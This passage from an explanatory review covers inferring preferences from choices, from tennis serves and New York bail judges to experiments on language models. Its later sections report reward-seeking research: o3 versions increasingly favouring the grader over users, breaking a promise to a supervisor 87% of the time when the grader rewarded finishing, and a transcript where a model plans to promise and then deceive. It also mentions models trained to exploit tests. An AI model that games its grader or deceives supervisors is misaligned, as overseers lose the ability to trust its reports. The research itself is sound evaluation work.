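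Tests of this kind are still uncommon in travel research. Tran and colleagues, who searched for studies up to August 2026, found only limited evidence from actual interventions or from applying a model to a different road network. Barnes and colleagues found that a reward learned in one region predicted routes less accurately in another. They attribute this to local preferences, but differences in the roads or the map data could also have contributed.

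### Tennis players who want to win

In some settings the observer already has a good idea of what people want and can infer their beliefs from their choices. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the server in a professional tennis match wants to win the service game. The server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body.

Suppose a player serves left and right equally often. If he makes softmax choices and cares only about winning, he must believe both directions give him the same chance. If he wins 80% of games after serving right and 75% after serving left in the same situation, his belief is wrong. Game theory predicts equal chances, because if one side were better, he would serve there more often and the receiver would learn to expect it.

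Anderson and colleagues studied Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal, Novak Djokovic and three other former world number ones. In a deliberately cautious test, they rejected the hypothesis that all serve directions gave the server an equal chance of winning for six of ten server-receiver pairings. They calculated that Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% just by choosing better serve directions, if Djokovic did not adapt. The gain is so large because small advantages accumulate over a game. A server who wins each point with probability 55% instead of 50% wins 62.3% of games instead of 50%.

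To find out why such good players chose badly, Anderson and colleagues fitted models in which the server maximises his chance of winning, given his own beliefs about how each serve will turn out. The fitted models had very little random noise, and in them the players believed the three directions were closer to equally good than they really were. The players' choices were nearly optimal given those beliefs, so Anderson and colleagues attribute the bad choices to mistaken beliefs rather than to an inability to optimise.

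The beliefs an observer infers in this way still depend on the assumed choice rule. In the best model for seven of the ten pairings, the server thinks no further ahead than the current point. When Anderson and colleagues assumed that servers plan for the whole game, the inferred beliefs were usually too pessimistic to fit the results. Researchers also disagree about whether players choose badly at all. Gauriot, Page and Wooders analysed nearly 500,000 serves and found that players' choices were consistent with equal chances of winning. Anderson and colleagues think their test can detect more because it includes serves at the body and treats the whole service game as a series of connected decisions.

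Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, studies how much risk players take on a serve. A risky serve is more likely to win the point outright but also more likely to miss. Earlier research found that players do not get this balance quite right. Dupuy instead assumes that they get it right given their preferences, which include how they win as well as whether they win. For example, they may prefer to win a point in a rally.

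For example, suppose a safe serve wins 60% of points, 20% outright and 40% in rallies, while a risky one wins 61%, 31% outright and 30% in rallies. A player who only wants to win should choose the risky one. If a point won outright is worth 1 to him and a point won in a rally is worth β, the safe serve is worth 0.20 + 0.40β and the risky one 0.31 + 0.30β. He should choose the safe serve if β is more than 1.1.

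Dupuy estimates that 119 of 151 players put extra weight on winning rallies, and the estimate is statistically significant for 76 of them. If they cared only about winning, the share of points they win on their serve would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. This would raise their chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points and their expected prize money at the 2025 US Open by $33,000. In support, Dupuy notes that some players say they want to enjoy themselves on court, and that top players spend about 90% of their training time on rallies, though rallies may simply need more practice.

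A player in the example might also serve safely because he wrongly thinks the safe serve wins more points. Dupuy rules this out by assuming players understand their own chances, while Anderson and colleagues rule out a taste for particular serves by assuming players only want to win. Since the two studies look at different choices, both could be right. A coach could help tell the explanations apart by showing players their statistics. A player who then changed his serve had probably been mistaken, while one who kept it might just enjoy rallies.

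### Judges and the preferences they could have

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) asks whether any preferences of a permitted kind, combined with accurate beliefs, could explain how judges in New York City decide which defendants to release before trial. Rambachan fixes neither the preferences nor the beliefs in advance. Under the city's rules, judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court.

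Let p be the probability that a defendant would fail to appear if released. Let c be the cost to the judge of releasing someone who fails to appear, and d the cost of detaining someone who would have appeared. A judge who minimises expected cost releases the defendant if

p × c ≤ (1 − p) × d, which means p ≤ d/(c + d)

So the judge releases people whose risk is below a threshold and detains those above it. An observer can't see c or d, and the judge may also have learned something in the courtroom that isn't in the record.

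Rambachan proves that without further assumptions the observer can almost never show that such a judge is mistaken. If c and d can vary with every recorded characteristic of the defendant, the observer can explain any pattern of releases by giving each kind of defendant its own threshold. The observer also doesn't know how the detained defendants would have behaved, and so can't rule out that the judge knew all of them would have failed to appear.

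To make refutation possible, Rambachan adds an exclusion restriction: some characteristics can affect the judge's beliefs about risk but not her costs. For example, she may be harsher towards defendants of one race, but a history of missed court dates matters to her only as a sign that the defendant may miss another. Among defendants of the same race, she must then have a single threshold, so

highest failure rate in any group she released ≤ lowest possible threshold ≤ highest failure rate consistent with the data in any group she detained

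Suppose that 35% of the people the judge released who had missed several court dates failed to appear again. Suppose also that, of the people she detained who were of the same race and had never missed a court date, at most 25% would have failed to appear if released. Her threshold would have to be at least 35% and at most 25%, so no permitted preferences can explain her choices if her beliefs are accurate.

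The 25% in this example is a limit on a rate nobody observed. Rambachan obtains such limits by comparing judges. Judges rotate through shifts, so those who work in the same court at similar times see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and 9 of them fail to appear. If the other 10 had been released, at most 19 of the 100 would have failed to appear. If a stricter judge releases 60 out of 100 similar defendants and 3 fail to appear, then at most 16 of the 40 she detained, or 40%, would have failed to appear.

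The main data cover 569,256 cases from 2008 to 2013. Rambachan tested the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. Even so, there were far too many combinations of characteristics to compare separately, so Rambachan trained a model to predict risk, using data on defendants whom other judges had released, and sorted each judge's cases into ten levels of predicted risk. The test compares people the judge released from the riskier half with people the same judge detained from the safer half.

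| What the judge's costs may depend on | Judges rejected | Judges rejected after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defendant | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction is needed because testing 25 judges is likely to reject some of them by chance. With the correction, the test still rejects between five and eight judges, depending on which preferences it permits. These numbers are minimums, because the bounds on what detained people would have done are often loose, so a judge with inaccurate beliefs may still pass.

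Rambachan concludes that the judges who failed the test respond too little to differences in risk, treating defendants who are very likely to appear in court and those who are very unlikely to as more alike than they are. The results were similar when Rambachan counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, to allow for the possibility that the judges were trying to prevent crime instead.

The exclusion restriction may be wrong. A judge might be especially reluctant to jail people who miss court because they are ill or homeless. Her threshold would then be higher for some defendants with a long history of missed court dates, and she could be acting on her own preferences with accurate beliefs. Rambachan suggests that researchers can also justify the restriction by social or legal rules about what should not influence a judge's preferences. The restriction would then be a normative assumption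 in Armstrong's sense, and a judge who fails the test might be breaking those rules without making a mistake by her own standards.

Rambachan also simulated replacing the rejected judges' decisions with an algorithm's. Using the algorithm only for defendants at the extremes of predicted risk, where these judges made their mistakes, never made the worst-case outcome worse and improved it by up to 20%. Replacing all of their decisions could make the worst-case outcome up to 25% worse, depending on how heavily Rambachan weighted avoiding detention against avoiding missed court dates.

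## Experiments on language models

A researcher can ask a language model the same question thousands of times without it remembering its earlier answers, and can change its beliefs by training it on new documents. Researchers can't do either with people, such as judges or tennis players. But a language model's choices are text, and a regular pattern in its answers might reflect a preference or only a habit of answering in a certain way.

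### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and told the models to answer only "A" or "B". Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options.

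They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies around a mean μ with variance σ², following a normal distribution:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If a kayak has mean 1, a horse has mean 0 and both have variance 1/2, the probability of picking the kayak over the horse is Φ(1), about 84%. The Bradley–Terry model uses one noise scale for every comparison, but this model lets some outcomes be noisier than others.

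Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisively each model chose, how often its preferences formed a cycle, and how well the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit. More capable models did better on all three. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, while the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time.

The fitted utilities also imply exchange rates between lives in different countries. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a × ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives. If two countries have the same a, but b is higher for the first by a × ln 10, then saving one life in the first has the same utility as saving ten in the second. From these curves, they estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference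 if asked directly.

The lack of circular preferences shows that the answers are not random. But a model could also rank outcomes consistently by how desirable they usually sound in its training text. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ranking changed little when they translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options. This rules out some superficial habits, but a model that ranked outcomes by how desirable they sound would also keep much the same ranking after these changes.

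### Option order and graded outcomes

Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always answering "A". They therefore average over both orders, and the resulting utilities predict other choices better. An observer could instead infer that GPT-4o slightly prefers the letter A, and that this preference decides close calls. Averaging assumes that GPT-4o does not care about the letter, which is sensible but is a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense.

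Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that some of the main findings did not replicate when they let a model say it was indifferent. They also gave five models an opinion survey and changed only its format, for example by reversing the answer scale. These changes often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in human surveys.

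A ranking of fixed outcomes may also fail to extend to new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions, from least to most desirable, of each of 100 outcomes, most of a kind that Mazeika and colleagues had used. They had models compare every version with the same 30 other outcomes. As an outcome improves, a coherent agent should never become less likely to choose it. On average, across 16 model configurations, 59.5% of the sequences of seven passed this test. Yet when the models compared two versions of an outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time.

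Larger models were not always more coherent. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54% of the time. Letting them reason before answering raised their pass rates to 59% and 74%.

This test is strict, because one small dip fails a sequence, though most of the sequences rose overall. It can also be too lenient, since a model that ignores the improvements altogether passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80%, but showed a reliable upward trend in only 58% of its sequences. So the results cast more doubt on whether the models have a precise utility function than on the broad direction of their choices.

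The preferences inferred from a model also depend on how the question is asked. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports that four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, frequently chose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. Psychologists found the same reversal in people in the 1970s. If the choice and the price both express how much the model values a gamble, no single utility function can fit them.

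### Dividing a budget

Economists have also given language models the budget tasks they use to test whether people's choices satisfy GARP. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 make decisions about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people scored in a parallel experiment. Rewording the choices changed the model's score, but telling it to answer as someone of a particular age or gender made little difference.

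*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that these tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets. It also reports a later study in which GPT models complied with GARP much less often when researchers gave them a role such as economist or biotechnology expert. A model might have a consistent utility function in each role but none that holds across roles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) raises the related difficulty that the theory is about a single agent choosing from explicit budgets, while these tests treat a prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase.

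Like a person, a model can pass the test by following a simple rule, such as putting every point in the account with the better exchange rate. It may do this because it has a preference for points, or only because it has learned that such exercises are done this way.

### From answers to actions

In most of these experiments, the model's answer has no consequences for it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead required 20 models to start on whichever task they chose. They criticise an earlier study, *Alignment Revisited* (2025), for comparing general principles with choices in concrete scenarios that were also hypothetical.

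When the models were offered a shorter and a longer version of a task, they chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and almost always preferred questions that invited the kind of reflective essay they wrote when free to write anything.

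Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the options and compared tasks that needed the same amount of text, so a habit of picking one position or of writing less does not easily explain the models' aversion to tedium. The taste for reflective essays also extends beyond one kind of question, since what the models wrote freely predicted what they chose when forced to choose. More capable models had circular preferences less often when choosing between questions. For occupational tasks, the evidence for this trend was weak after Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly favoured one position.

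A model that really wants an outcome might also work harder to bring it about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fit. Each model was then asked to enter a writing or translation competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. Other language models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake.

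| What Zhou and Ackerman compared | How often the first kind of entry won |
|---|---|
| A prize the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51% |
| Strong encouragement to do well, against none | 77% |
| Calling the model "world-class", against "skilled" | 61% |
| A harmful cause as the prize, against no prize | 40% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better when urged to, and the harmful causes made their work worse, so they did not ignore the prize. But they may not have believed that a sponsor existed, and an agent with exactly the fitted utilities would have no reason to try harder for a prize it considered fictional. Zhou and Ackerman also cite *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their pattern of refusals,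 but had mixed effects or none on how well they did a task.

### How goal-directed a model is

Anyone who infers a utility function from behaviour presupposes that the behaviour is directed at something. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how far this is true for a given utility function. For every level of expected utility the agent could reach, they take the policy that reaches it with the most randomness, which is a softmax policy. They then find which of these policies best predicts the agent. For a single decision among k actions, the score is

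the largest value of Σ π(a) × ln(k × P(a)), over the softmax policies P

where π(a) is how often the agent takes action a. Suppose a model chooses between two outcomes, one of which has a higher utility. If it picks the better one every time, it scores ln 2, about 0.69. If it does so 90% of the time it scores 0.37, and if it picks at random it scores 0. A model that always picks the worse outcome also scores 0.69, since the lowest level of expected utility counts too. A high score shows that the utility function explains the behaviour, but not that the agent is pursuing it rather than avoiding it.

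The observer has to supply the utility function to be tested. *Agents and Devices* had the same limitation, since its result depended on the list of possible goals. The title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a paper that cites both works, describes this difficulty well. The score also depends on the setting. The models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment would score highly when choosing between outcomes, but presumably close to zero when writing to obtain one.

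Mazeika and colleagues looked for goal-directedness in two other ways. They asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. They also wrote 20 scenarios in which one situation could lead to another, such as hard work leading to a promotion. In more capable models, the value of an earlier situation more closely matched the value of the situations it was likely to lead to. The pattern disappeared when the stated probabilities were unrealistic, for example when hard work made promotion less likely. This suggests that the models value some situations as means to others, but the experiment measured only how they rank situations and didn't test what they do to reach them.

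Researchers can also try to predict a model's choices with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. If the model happens to prefer mathematics problems, the probe might predict its choices merely by recognising mathematics. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* proposes testing for this by changing the context so that the model prefers something else. The probe's predictions should then stay accurate if it tracks what the model values, but not if it only recognises mathematics.

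### Recovering what training rewarded

Developers often know what reward they used to train a language model, so they can check whether IRL recovers it, as in the tests on simulated agents. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) trains a language model using a reward model that scores text for toxicity, then applies IRL to the language model's output. *IR³* (2026) uses IRL to look for reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the scoring. It builds the inferred reward as a separate network that researchers can break down and analyse, and notes that few people have used IRL to audit models trained on human feedback.

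Even a perfect match would show only what the training rewarded. A model may avoid insults out of habit, because users dislike them, or because it expects them to lower its score. As long as insults do lower the score, the model's output could be the same in all three cases.

Knowing what a model believes would make it easier to infer its preferences from its decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then infer how it weighs different errors. For example, if a model recommends treatment whenever it gives a disease a probability above 20%, it treats a missed case as four times as bad as a needless treatment. However, the probabilities a model states may not be the ones it acts on.

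### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A researcher can change a model's beliefs instead of relying on the ones it states. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this method to test whether models try to please their grader, the automated process that scores their work in training. When the grader rewards what users want, a model that cares about users behaves the same as one that cares about its score.

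Changing one of a model's beliefs is not enough to identify its preferences, because its other beliefs may change too. Suppose a model learns that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and starts using them instead of loops. It may want a better score, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early trials. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favoured comprehensions. The model adopted them because it concluded that the leadership must support the law.

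They therefore set the two parties against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. In the shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second copy

Three idealised models show how this separates the explanations:

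| What decides the model's style | Comprehensions in the first copy | Comprehensions in the second copy | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the grader wants | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| What users want | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Its own habit | 70% | 70% | 0 |

In these experiments the researcher chooses the forecast, whereas the woman at the window could never be sure which one the walker had heard. A difference between the two copies therefore shows whose wishes carry more weight.

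Højmark and colleagues instilled the beliefs by training each copy on about 9,200 invented articles, memos and other documents. The documents described what each party wanted but never how AI models behave, so that the model would have no behaviour to imitate. They chose training over the simpler method of stating the beliefs in the prompt because a model might not believe the prompt or might realise it was being tested.

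To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models they had trained, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the training had at least moved that model towards users. A more independent check used models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit their tests. In one of these models, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points.

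They then studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. Their preferences among the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks but small or uncertain on others.

The same method works for honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish the work only by using it. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the opposite.

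| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% shows that the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded. An observer who saw only the 9% might conclude instead that it valued keeping promises. A task about falsifying reports gave a similar result.

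This is stronger evidence about preferences than a consistent set of answers, because it shows what the model does when two explanations predict different actions. However, the results come from one training run, and the inference requires the model to absorb both beliefs equally well. Differences between the documents about each party could bias the gap in any one version, but they can't easily explain why the gap grew, since every version was trained on the same documents. Højmark and colleagues also found that later versions learning or recalling the documents better did not adequately explain the increase.

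The experiment does not show why the model cares about the grader's wishes. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid being modified. A model that wanted to serve OpenAI might treat the grader, which OpenAI built, as better evidence of the company's real wishes than its leaders' statements. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues acknowledge they hand-picked, the late version recalls that the leadership forbids deception, works out that the grader would fail an honest answer, and decides to make the promise and break it.
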